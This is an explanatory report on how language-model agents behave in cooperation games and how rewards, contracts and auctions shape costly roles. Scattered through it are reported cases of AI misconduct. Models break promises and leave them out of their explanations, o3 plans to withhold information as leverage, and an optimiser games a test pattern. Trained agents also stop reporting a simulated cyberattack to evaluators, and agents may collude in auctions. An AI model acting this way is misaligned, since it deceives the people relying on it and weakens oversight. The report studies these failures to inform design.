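A player that trusts the other announcements should volunteer only if nobody else has promised to. Across all combinations of announcements, such a player breaks its own promise in exactly half, at every group size. GPT-5-mini broke 50% of its promises at all eight sizes. Llama-3.3-70B broke 67% with three agents and 55% with ten, too many for all of them to have been profitable. Qwen3-235B broke none with three or four agents and 5% with ten. With three agents, it even kept its promise to abstain when nobody else had promised to volunteer, which would cost every player $5. The average rate across the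 nine models stayed between 35% and 41%, with no trend as groups grew.

A model that follows its self-interest this closely can still leave the role unfilled. If exactly one agent has promised to volunteer, it should keep its promise, because withdrawing would cost it $5. But if two have promised and each trusts the other to volunteer, both should withdraw, and then nobody volunteers. So a sign-up list for a costly role should accept only one name.

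Some models were even less likely to keep promises to contribute to a public good. Shi and colleagues also ran the game with 5 tokens and a factor of 1.5, in groups of three to five. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promises in 83% of cases, the rate expected from a model that breaks every promise to give anything. Qwen3-30B broke none. Equilibrium theory predicts the 83% rate but not Qwen3-30B's behavior, although the rules and the prompt were the same.

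Reading the agents' explanations would not reliably reveal broken promises. Across all six games in the study, when GPT-5-mini broke an announced promise, its explanation left out the announcement in 83% of cases, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the prompt assigned these promises, and models might behave differently with promises they chose themselves. Shi and colleagues expect models to break those too, but did not test this.

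### Habits that ignore the stakes

Huynh and colleagues ran the six-player collective-risk dilemma with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the first test, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%. For every model except Grok, each copy gave roughly an equal share of the target, 20 units, at every risk above zero. Human players in an earlier experiment with these rules responded more to the level of risk. Half of their groups reached the target at a 90% risk, but none did at 10%.

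Strong caution could explain why a model would give 20 units to avoid a 10% risk, but not why four of the five models still gave units when the risk was zero. In that case, Claude, Gemini and Qwen gave between 18 and 21 units each, Grok gave 37, and only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing.

In another test, each model played with five scripted partners. In some games the partners never contributed, so the target of 120 units was out of reach. In others, each partner gave the maximum of 4 units every round, so they reached the target by the sixth round without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to give nothing, but no model did this. The table shows the average number of units each model wasted per game, out of a possible 40. The figures in brackets show how many of those units it gave after the outcome was settled.

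| Model | Partners who never gave | Partners who gave the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The models did not know that their partners followed a script, so some early contributions may have been reasonable attempts to find out how the others would play. This does not explain the units in brackets. Arithmetic errors might explain some of them, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. Across all types of scripted partner, the models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be the equal share.

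The prompt partly explains this. Its standard version included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target but didn't specify the player's own goal. At zero risk, neutral wording made little difference, but telling the models that only their own payoff mattered cut Claude's contribution from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4, while Grok's barely changed. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contribution to the risk as the theory predicts, giving 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

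In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but in the game they contributed almost the same amount at every level. An inability to do the calculation therefore does not fully explain why they failed to adjust to risk. A designer cannot find out what an agent will do by asking it which choice is better.

#### Mixing models with different habits

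All-Gemini groups always reached the target, because almost every copy gave exactly 2 units in every round. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When five Gemini agents played with one Qwen agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When the pool was one round of equal shares short of the target, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time, although its contribution could be decisive. Groups of Claude or Grok agents tended to give more than their share, so they could make up for the missing contribution.

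Some of the models also free-rode on generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents. A test that uses only copies of the same model would miss both effects.

### Playing against copies of oneself

Many teams consist of copies, and superrational copies should cooperate more once they know it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models behave differently when told they are playing themselves. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly, so each contributed point returned 0.8 to its giver. Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

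When both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, the four models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round if they believed they were playing against themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, the same belief lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Superrationality might explain the increase, but not the decrease.

The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of their opponent every round and no longer asked for their reasoning. The changes for payoff-maximising pairs then ranged from -0.6 to +0.5 points.

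In a third study, four real copies of one model played together, for 50 games in each condition. When Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions that favoured the group, knowing it was playing with copies of itself raised its contributions by up to about 2.5 points per round. When its instructions favoured itself, knowing this made no significant difference. Under the same selfish instructions, Llama 4 contributed less and Qwen3 contributed more. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instructions. Newer models may react differently, but these results give a designer no reason to expect copies to cooperate just because they know they are copies.

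### Using the predictions in a design

Equilibrium analysis can still find faults in a design before anyone runs it. It shows whether a volunteer would be better off refusing, whether two promises could cancel each other out, and at what risk a shared target stops being worth reaching. But it can't predict the failure rate. The 13% for the server team assumes that all five agents randomise in exactly the right proportion, and none of these experiments found a model doing that. The real failure rate could be 100% if all five habitually wait, or zero if all five habitually volunteer, in which case they would use 50,000 tokens on a job that needs 10,000.

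The designer therefore has to measure the habit, using the prompt and mix of models that the team will use. It may then be easier to design around the habit than to change it. For example, a team of agents that reliably give equal shares needs a target slightly above the real requirement, so that one missed contribution does not make the project fail.

#### What happens when high earners spread

A habit that benefits the group may not last if operators keep whichever agents score highest. In the collective-risk dilemma, a player who gives less can always expect to keep more than its teammates, unless the risk is 100% and the group fails. Suppose five agents give 20 units each and a sixth gives only 18, so the pool misses the target at a 90% risk. The sixth agent can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. All six would have kept 20 if the sixth had also given 20, but an operator who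 compares only these six agents will pick the one that caused the failure.

Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection using the payoffs from their experiments. Agents tended to copy the model of a higher earner. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen spread most. At a 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. When 30 agents mixed at random into groups of six, Gemini's equal-share behavior spread most at risks of 50% and 90%. Agents could now copy earners from other groups, and groups full of Gemini did far better than groups full of Qwen. At a 10% risk, Qwen still spread most.

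Making the groups themselves larger has the opposite effect and lowers welfare. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies as code, following instructions to be either selfish or collective. A simulated population of 512 users then copied the model and instruction of users who earned more. In a public goods game with groups of four, 40% of users ended up with collective instructions, and welfare reached 65% on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%). With groups of 64, 11% of users ended up with collective instructions, and welfare was 4%. In their threshold game, welfare was 57% with groups of four and 23% with groups of 64.

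Small groups protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only cooperators, and those groups earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperators. An operator who wants to keep the best performers should therefore run many small teams and compare agents across all of them, instead of ranking the members of one large team against each other.

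## Setting training rewards for costly roles

An operator who keeps the highest-scoring agents shapes behavior slowly, one whole agent at a time. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts individual actions, so the designer's choice of reward affects whether agents learn to take or avoid a costly role.

Suppose five agents each have a 30% chance of solving their own task. One of them can raise each of the others' chances to 40% by giving up its own. A solved task scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, so the group's expected score is 1.5 if that agent keeps working on its task and 1.6 if it gives up its chance.

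### Comparing the rewards

An individual reward gives each agent its own score. A team reward gives every agent the group total, here the sum of the five scores. A difference reward gives an agent the group total minus what the total would have been without that agent's action. A designer can also use a mixture, with weight t on the team's average score and 1 − t on the agent's own. The table shows what the agent can expect from each choice.

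| Reward | Formula | Keeps working | Gives up its chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | own score | 0.30 | 0 |
| Team | group total | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Difference | group total − total without this agent's action | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mixture, t = 0.5 | (1 − t) × own score + t × team average | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The difference reward subtracts 1.2 in both cases, because that is what the other four would score without any help.

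The agent learns to keep working under the individual reward and to give up its chance under the team or difference reward. Under the mixture, giving up its chance is worth 0.32t and working is worth 0.3, so the agent gives up its chance only if t is above about 0.94.

The threshold is this high because the mixture uses the team's average, which rises by only 0.02. If the designer put the weight on the group total instead, the threshold would be 0.75. Averaging also gives each teammate's gain less weight as the team grows. At t = 0.5, an agent in a team of five counts a teammate's gain at one-sixth of its own (this fraction is its relatedness weight), but in a team of 20 the fraction is only one twenty-first.

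### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

This mixture comes from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to control a team of five heroes in the video game Dota 2. Each hero earned rewards for events such as collecting gold, and a setting called "team spirit" corresponded to t. Each hero kept its own rewards when team spirit was 0, and all five split the rewards equally when it was 1.

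A hero lost 1 point when it died and gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold. Suppose a hero's death let a teammate collect 400 gold, worth 2.4 points. Ignoring the game's other rewards, the hero that died would benefit only if team spirit was above 0.78. But OpenAI gave some rewards directly to every hero, including 2.25 points for destroying an outer tower, so a hero that had to die to bring down the tower would gain more than it lost even with team spirit at 0. Deciding which results count as shared can matter as much as setting team spirit.

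OpenAI's researchers wanted the heroes to end up playing for the team, with team spirit at 1. They used lower values early in training because a hero rewarded for its teammates' good moves has trouble learning which of its own moves were good.

### Agents with poor prospects

If the agent in the example has only a 5% chance of solving its task, while the other four still have 30%, the threshold for t falls from 0.94 to about 0.42. In general, an agent in a team of N gains by accepting a private cost c for a group benefit b when

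t > N × c / ((N − 1) × c + b)

At t = 0.5, the agent gives up its chance if that chance is below about 7%. With the full team reward, it gives up any chance below 40%. An agent with no chance left will give up at any t above zero.

So agents with poor prospects are the most willing to give up their runs. If they judge their prospects correctly, this keeps the group's loss as small as possible. But suppose the help raises each teammate's chance by only 5 percentage points, for a group benefit of 0.2. An agent with a 30% chance should refuse, even under a team reward. If it wrongly believes its chance is 5%, it will accept, and the group will lose 0.1 points on average. Anyone who can persuade an agent that its task is hopeless can therefore get it to give up its run for a smaller benefit to the group.

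Agents' prospects are also poor early in training, before they have learned their tasks. If t is high from the start, agents may learn to give up their chances when they should be learning to use them, which is another reason to raise t gradually.

### Why team rewards are hard to learn from

A team reward ranks the two choices correctly, but an agent may need many runs to learn which is better. The number of solved tasks typically varies by about 1 from run to run, while the agent's choice changes the average by only 0.1. The agent would need about 800 runs with each choice before the measured gap was likely to be twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Working out which agent's actions produced a shared result is called the credit assignment problem.

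Larger teams make this harder. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) showed that the noise in a shared reward grows in proportion to the number of agents. In an earlier simulation described in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, 168 agents each chose a night to go out, and each was expected to learn little from a reward that all 168 received.

#### Agents that stop contributing

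When a team succeeds, a shared reward reinforces whatever each member did, even if a member did nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports this problem in language models trained in pairs, with a "meta-thinking" agent and a reasoning agent. After training, the reasoning agent often produced blank output and left the work to its partner, which led to wrong answers. Instructions that discouraged trivial responses only partly solved the problem.

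This kind of idleness can arise even though each agent would earn more by working. Free-riding also requires a penalty that falls only on the agent that works. Suppose each of the five agents loses 0.1 points for the tokens it uses when it works. Working adds 0.3 to the group total but only 0.06 to the average, so an agent does better by idling if it receives the average and by working if it receives the total.

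#### Too many volunteers

Even with a correct reward, agents have to decide which one takes the loss. Suppose any of the five can give up its chances, but a second sacrifice adds no help and lowers the expected total to 1.2. Identical agents that cannot communicate do best if each makes the sacrifice about 5% of the time. The group's expected total is then 1.513 points, which achieves only about an eighth of the gain possible from assigning the sacrifice to one agent.

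### Training language models on one shared result

Despite these problems, a plain team reward can work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to run small organisations. One copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others as specialists, who shared files and a message board. They compared 16 attempts at each task and gave every agent in an attempt the same credit, based on how well the whole organisation did, without estimating any agent's contribution.

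After 200 training steps, organisations of up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average across all 16. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Much of the improvement came from using more tokens. A single agent given the same number of tokens achieved about four-fifths of the gain, though it took around three times as long. Zarov and colleagues also used very large batches, with up to 900 groups of attempts per update, and doubt that this method alone would work for hundreds of agents. But they note that in earlier StarCraft experiments, training agents on a team reward worked as well as methods designed to assign credit. A designer with a small team of agents can reasonably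 try the team reward first.

### What a difference reward costs

A difference reward ranks an agent's choices in the same order as the group total, as long as the number it subtracts does not depend on the agent's choice. In the example, it subtracts 1.2 either way, so the gap of 0.1 stays the same.

The subtracted total must reflect how teammates would have scored without the agent's help. Deleting only the agent's own score from the final list turns the difference reward back into an individual reward. If the agent gave up its chance, the total is 1.6 with or without its score of zero, so its reward is 0. If it kept working, its expected reward is 0.3.

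#### Removing an agent

The direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team again without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* with a "thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "solver" that gives the final answer. The thinker's reward was the pair's result minus the solver's result when working alone, so it earned nothing if the solver did equally well alone. The solver needed a different reward, because removing it would leave no answer to score.

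With one training method, this beat a shared reward on the MATH500 test for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Results on other tests were uneven, and on AMC23, a set of competition problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method also used extra scoring runs, so the comparison did not hold the amount of computation equal.

Removing each agent in turn from a team of five takes six runs per attempt instead of one. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all possible subsets of the team, need far more runs, because five agents form 32 subsets and 20 form over a million. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this method as impractical for teams of the size companies use.

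A rerun can add noise. If it could repeat the teammates' random draws, the agent in the example would need about 230 runs with each choice instead of 800. If the teammates sample again, as language models normally do, the agent would need nearly 1,500. The designer can reduce the noise by averaging several reruns, but each one takes more compute.

#### Replacing one message

Removing an agent also puts its teammates in an unusual situation, since they may receive a blank where they expected a plan. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, instead replaced one message with alternatives that the same agent might have written, then let the rest of the team finish. With four continuations per alternative, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, while predictions from a model trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. A two-agent team trained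 with this method scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with a shared score.

The number of partial runs grows with the number of decisions. Testing four alternatives with four continuations each, at five decision points, takes 80 partial runs for one task. The method also requires a record of everything that affects what happens next. That is difficult when an agent crashes a live service or destroys a robot, because restoring the message log does not restore the service or robot. To train agents for such roles, the designer needs a simulator or a saved copy of the environment.

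#### Estimating contributions from existing runs

Deshmukh and colleagues avoid extra scoring by fitting a statistical model to a batch of completed runs. The model assigns a value to each agent's action and adds these values to predict the team's result. They then estimate how an action changed what later agents did. In Python coding, the shortfall in reward during training was 61% smaller with this method than with a shared reward.

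A simple sum over agents represents sacrifices poorly, because the value of a sacrifice depends on how many other agents make one. The first agent to give up its chance raises the group total by 0.1, but the second lowers it by 0.4. The model can represent this only if the designer adds terms for combinations of agents. Deshmukh and colleagues tested such terms in a small game.

If the loss is meant to produce information, the designer may be able to reward that information directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that credits the specific words in which an agent shares something useful, and separately rewards useful requests. An agent that risks its run to learn something could then earn credit for its report even if the team fails for another reason.

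### Subagents and agents with their own scores

Rewarding a subagent for its orchestrator's result is also a form of shared reward, but the subagent does not learn to weigh its own score against the group's, because it has no score of its own. If crashing its session raises the orchestrator's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the subagent's expected reward rises by 0.1. By contrast, if the five agents in the main example receive the group total, the one that crashes must give up 0.3 of its own score to gain 0.4 for the others.

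The two kinds of training may therefore produce different habits. A subagent can earn high rewards by following the orchestrator's instructions without understanding how they help. If it later has its own score, it may still give that score up when told to, even if the group gains little. An agent trained on the group total has more reason to compare its own loss with the group's gain. A designer could tell these habits apart by varying the group's gain while keeping the instruction the same.

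Recent systems differ in whether they train subagents. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained the orchestrator and froze its subagents, because they could not reliably assign credit and found joint training unstable. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system that trains both and divides the team's credit among subagents according to what their reports contributed.

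DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a bonus for delegating and communicating and a penalty for taking too long. With an eight-hour limit, its best teams reached 30.0% on ProgramBench, a programming test, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. But a bonus for communication can reward messages that help nobody, and the results do not separate the bonus's effect from that of the shared task reward.

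### A bonus for contributing

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward to stop free-riding among language models that work in sequence. Their method, MAC-SPGG, treats the work as a public goods game. Each model sees either the previous model's output or all earlier outputs, then writes its own. The last output is the team's answer. Each agent receives

−cost + (ρ/n) × C − P (only if C < B) + γ × (c/B) × C

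Here the cost is the agent's own effort, such as tokens, and n is the number of agents. C is the score of the final answer and B is the pass mark. The second term gives each agent a share of the final score, scaled by ρ. If C is below B, every agent receives the penalty P. The last term is a bonus, scaled by γ, that depends on the final score and the score c of the agent's own output. With a pass mark of 0.8, a final score of 0.9 and γ = 0.5, an agent whose output scores 0.8 gets a bonus of 0.45, and one whose output scores 0.2 gets about 0.11.

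Liang and colleagues proved that when ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has only one equilibrium that holds at every step of the sequence. In it, every agent contributes and the answer passes. However, their condition on ρ already requires an agent's share of an extra point to exceed the highest cost of producing one. If each point of contribution adds a point to the final score, agents gain by contributing even without the bonus, so the game is not a social dilemma.

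The tests used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. Training adjusted a controller that guides how each model generates its output. When models received only the previous output, the team scored 75% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 95% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 71% and 84% for majority voting. On HumanEval, a programming test, the team scored 73.8% when models received all earlier outputs, barely above the 72.6% that Llama scored alone with worked examples in its prompt.

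Tests with three copies of Qwen show how much of the gain came from fixing a weak arrangement. In the table, each copy in a sequence receives only the previous copy's output.

| Arrangement | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen with worked examples | 67% | 92% |
| Three copies without MAC-SPGG | 71% | 77% |
| Three copies with MAC-SPGG | 78% | 94% |

On GSM8K, running three copies in sequence made the results much worse, and MAC-SPGG raised them to slightly above those of a single model. The improvement on MMLU was larger. Teams that ended with the smallest model scored between 44% and 56% on MMLU, while teams in any other order scored at least 69%. None of the comparisons used the same controller with a plain team reward, so it is unclear whether the bonus itself caused the improvements.

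MAC-SPGG suits roles in which the agent's sacrifice is effort. It would discourage an agent from giving up its own output, because an output that scores near zero earns almost no bonus, however much it helps the others. For the agent in the main example, a team or difference reward is a better choice.

### When habits outlast the reward

Agents can carry habits from training into settings with different scoring rules. An agent that learned to give up its 30% chance to raise a shared total may do the same when an operator scores it individually. The operator then loses the result it wanted, and the agents that benefit may belong to someone else. This is one proposed explanation for the July 2026 conduct of OpenAI's agents.

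Zarov and colleagues tested their model in games it had not been trained on and found no general shift toward cooperation. In a public goods game, average contributions were 49% of the available tokens at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In another game, players could earn more if at least six of eight took a risk together. The share willing to take the risk fell from 98% to 56%, and the agents increasingly explained that the safe option was guaranteed.

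The researchers also simulated an undersea crew of eight whose air would last only if two members left and died. Some agents left at every tested stage of training, so the results do not show that the team reward created this behavior. Training reduced unnecessary deaths from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But at step 200, two of the 30 crews ran out of air. Both crews had drawn lots, but most of the agents chosen refused to go and nobody else volunteered.

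Rewarding only the group's result may also make agents less likely to involve outsiders. In a simulated cyberattack, the model's agents refused to take part at every stage of training. At step 50, at least one agent reported the attack to the human evaluation team in 77% of runs, but by step 200 no agent did. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded outside reports, though they did not test that explanation. They plan to try rewarding such reports directly.

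## Paying agents and choosing who bears the cost

An operator who rents a model cannot change how its developer trained it, but can change what each agent gains or loses during a run. The operator can give agents tokens, money or points toward their final scores, and can choose which agent takes a role that leaves it worse off.

### Why dividing the output fails

Suppose five agents split their team's earnings equally. One of them could double-check a shared file, which would earn the team 1 more but cost the checker 0.5 in tokens. The checker would receive only 0.2 of that gain and lose 0.3 overall, even though the team would gain twice what the check costs. With equal shares, an agent takes an action worth 1 to the team only if it costs the agent less than 0.2, so the team misses every such action that costs between 0.2 and 1.

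An operator who could see whether an agent had done a check could pay for it directly. Moral hazard arises when nobody can observe effort and the agent making it bears the cost, so agents put in too little. Dividing the team's reward unequally only shifts the problem to other agents, because raising the checker's share to 60% leaves 10% for each of the other four.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that when a rule divides exactly what the team produces, based only on the total, it cannot be an equilibrium for every agent to choose the efficient effort. Efficient effort maximises the team's output minus everyone's costs. He found that solving this problem takes someone outside the team. The theorem assumes that agents care only about their own pay and effort, and that they can adjust their effort by small amounts.

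*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the reason. Suppose one of five agents slacks a little and output falls by 1. At the efficient level, producing that last unit costs an agent about 1, so its pay must fall by about 1 to deter it. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut all five agents' pay by 1, or 5 in total. A rule that pays out exactly the output can cut total pay by only 1.

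### What an outside payer changes

An operator outside the team can pay the agents from the output and keep the rest. Suppose each of five agents can make one check that costs it 0.5 and adds 1 to the output. The operator promises each agent 0.6 if the output reaches 5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that skips its check saves 0.5 but loses 0.6, so no agent gains by skipping alone. If all five make their checks, the operator pays out 3 and keeps 2.

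Under this contract, an agent should skip its check if the other four skip theirs, since it can't reach the target alone. One unlucky failure also leaves all five agents unpaid. The operator then keeps all 4 units of output, twice what it keeps when everyone succeeds, so it would profit from making one agent fail.

In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) showed that such contracts do not generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. He also found that risk-averse teams can sometimes manage without an outside payer. His "massacre" contract punishes every agent but one after a bad result. The spared agent can receive what the others lose, so the budget still balances.

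According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a team can generally balance its budget and still get efficient effort if its output is measured on enough separate dimensions. Five agents that each choose one kind of effort need only two dimensions, such as the number of tests a program passes and its running time. The two measures must respond differently to different agents' work, so that the pattern of a shortfall gives some information about who caused it.

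If the operator rewards agents with points, it can create as many as it likes, so it can credit all five agents with the full value of each check, as a team reward does in training. The budget limits the operator only when the reward is scarce, such as money or tokens. But points motivate an agent only if it acts to increase them, and the operator has to test whether it does.

### Paying agents to check for one another

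*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns moral hazard into a game for two agents. Each agent must choose from a list containing one unsafe option, which only its partner can identify. An agent first chooses either to answer an easy question for 0.35 points or to skip it and spend 0.10 points looking up its partner's unsafe option. It can then post an anonymous warning. A correct final choice earns an agent 0.15 points, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

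An agent therefore loses 0.45 points for each look-up. With that fee, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always succeeded, Claude Opus 4.8's succeeded 78% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1's succeeded 22% of the time, and Fable 5's never succeeded. None of the 14 open-weight models had a success rate above 27%.

Malenfant then varied the fee. Two agents that both look up do better than two that both answer their own questions as long as the fee is below 0.30. But once the fee passes 0.15, an agent that expects its partner to look up does better by answering its own question, which makes the game a social dilemma. Both models followed the pair's interest more closely than their own. Sol still looked up 70% of the time at a fee of 0.30, and Opus 46%. At 0.40, where looking up left even the pair worse off, the rates fell to 4% and 13%.

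#### Changing the agent's share

In a second experiment, a script played the partner, and Malenfant varied the model's share of the joint prize. The prize totaled 1 point, so at a fee of 0.10 points, looking up was worthwhile only if the model's share was above 45%.

Sol never looked up when doing so would lose it 0.05 points, and always did when it would gain 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. An operator can steer such models precisely, but setting their share slightly too low will stop them from making useful checks.

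Fable looked up in 98% of the decisions where looking up lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46%. When the loss was 0.05, Opus looked up only 15% of the time, so it must have done so more often at some larger losses. Both models always identified which choice had the higher payoff, so neither had misunderstood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

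Fable checked much less often in the full game than in the scripted test, doing so only 27% of the time at the standard fee. Formatting may explain part of the difference, because fewer than half of its outputs in the full game were valid. An operator who had seen only the scripted test would still have badly overestimated how often Fable checks.

#### Paying for the result or for the check

Malenfant also had an automatic tool rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game score. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its look-up rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions were to assume that the option with the highest visible value was unsafe, which was always true in that version of the game. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

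He then built a method that gives credit for a look-up only if it improves the result over the best alternative without one. The method also varies the hidden option during optimisation so that no fixed pattern works. With the resulting instructions, Muse looked up every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game, but it kept paying for look-ups it didn't need. In the reversed version, only 7% of its look-ups left the team better off than the best alternative.

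### When helping costs nothing

Agents sometimes refuse to help even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise total revenue for the system. A simple program that always requested information, sent it and submitted tasks without delay completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

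OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

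The automated requests may have changed the models' behavior as well as measured it. When requests were automated, o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%, although it had answered 95% of requests when the agents made their own.

The researchers then tried two remedies separately. One was a three-step protocol that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, compared with $10,000 for a finished task.

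| Model | Tasks completed, as a share of the optimum | Change with the protocol | Change with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | +64% | +20% |
| o3 | 17% | +83% | +191% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | +21% | +10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | +99% | +75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | +78% | +47% |
| o3-mini | 50% | +25% | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | +6% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | +2% | +1% |

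Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that struggle with the task, while bonuses help models that withhold information. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the optimum, which fits this conclusion. But GPT-5-mini also withheld information, and the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol included an instruction to answer requests, so it also addressed withholding.

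An operator should try the protocol first because it costs almost nothing. Small bonuses can add up, and a task that needs four pieces from other agents can trigger $4,000 in bonuses, or 40% of its value. The operator also has to fund them from outside the team's earnings, as Holmstrom's theorem suggests.

### Choosing who serves

If only one agent needs to take a costly role, the operator also has to decide which one. Suppose a job comes up three times, and doing it once costs agent A 2 tokens, agent B 5 and agent C 9. The operator could appoint an agent, rotate the role, draw lots each time or hold a reverse auction, in which agents bid the price they would accept and the lowest bidder gets the job.

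| Method | Who serves | Agents' total cost over three jobs | Does the operator need to know the costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the cheapest | A each time | 6 | Yes |
| Rotation | A, B and C once each | 16 | No |
| Lottery | Random each time | 16 on average | No |
| Reverse auction | A each time | 6 | No, if bids are honest |

Rotation and lotteries spread the burden, but here they use 10 more of the agents' tokens than always choosing A. If the role ends the holder's run, rotation only sets the order in which agents are lost, and the last in line may never have to serve. A lottery gives every agent the same risk at the start. Rotation, lotteries and appointments don't give a selfish agent a reason to serve.

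A reverse auction pays the agent that does the job. In the second-price version, the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid. If all three agents bid their true costs, A does the job and receives 5, for a gain of 3.

No agent can gain by lying about its cost, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives. If A bids 4 instead of its true cost of 2, it still receives B's bid of 5. If A bids 6, B wins and A loses its gain of 3. If B bids 1 to win the job, it receives A's bid of 2 for work that costs it 5. The operator should cap the payment at what the job is worth. With a cap of 4, A receives 4, and honest bidding is still best.

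*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) uses this kind of auction to choose among providers that sell access to language models. Over time, the winner's average profit margin approaches the gap between its cost and the second-lowest cost among providers that meet the quality standard. In the tests, margins ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the standard. The payer saves most when the two cheapest qualifying providers have similar costs.

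#### What breaks the auction

**Collusion.** If B agrees to bid 9, A receives 9 instead of 5, and the two can share the extra 4. Agents that can message one another can easily arrange this, especially if they are copies of one model. Sealed bids, a ban on messages during bidding and a price ceiling limit the damage.

If the operator writes "serving costs you 2 tokens" in agent A's instructions but never takes the tokens away, A loses nothing by serving or by misstating its cost. An operator who wrote the costs already knows them and could appoint A directly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes testing honesty by giving three bidders values such as 40, 65 and 90 in their prompts. This would show whether agents bid the values they were given, but not whether they would report a real loss honestly.

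*Agora* (2026) avoids relying on such claims. Its software calculates each agent's bid from the model's actual price and speed and from its confidence, corrected against past performance.

**The same agent may always bid lowest.** The auction in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* sends nearly all the work to one provider. In a team, A would serve every time until its budget ran out, though its last tokens might be worth far more than the 2 it bids each time it serves. A should raise its bid as its reserves shrink. If it doesn't, the operator can limit how often any agent serves.

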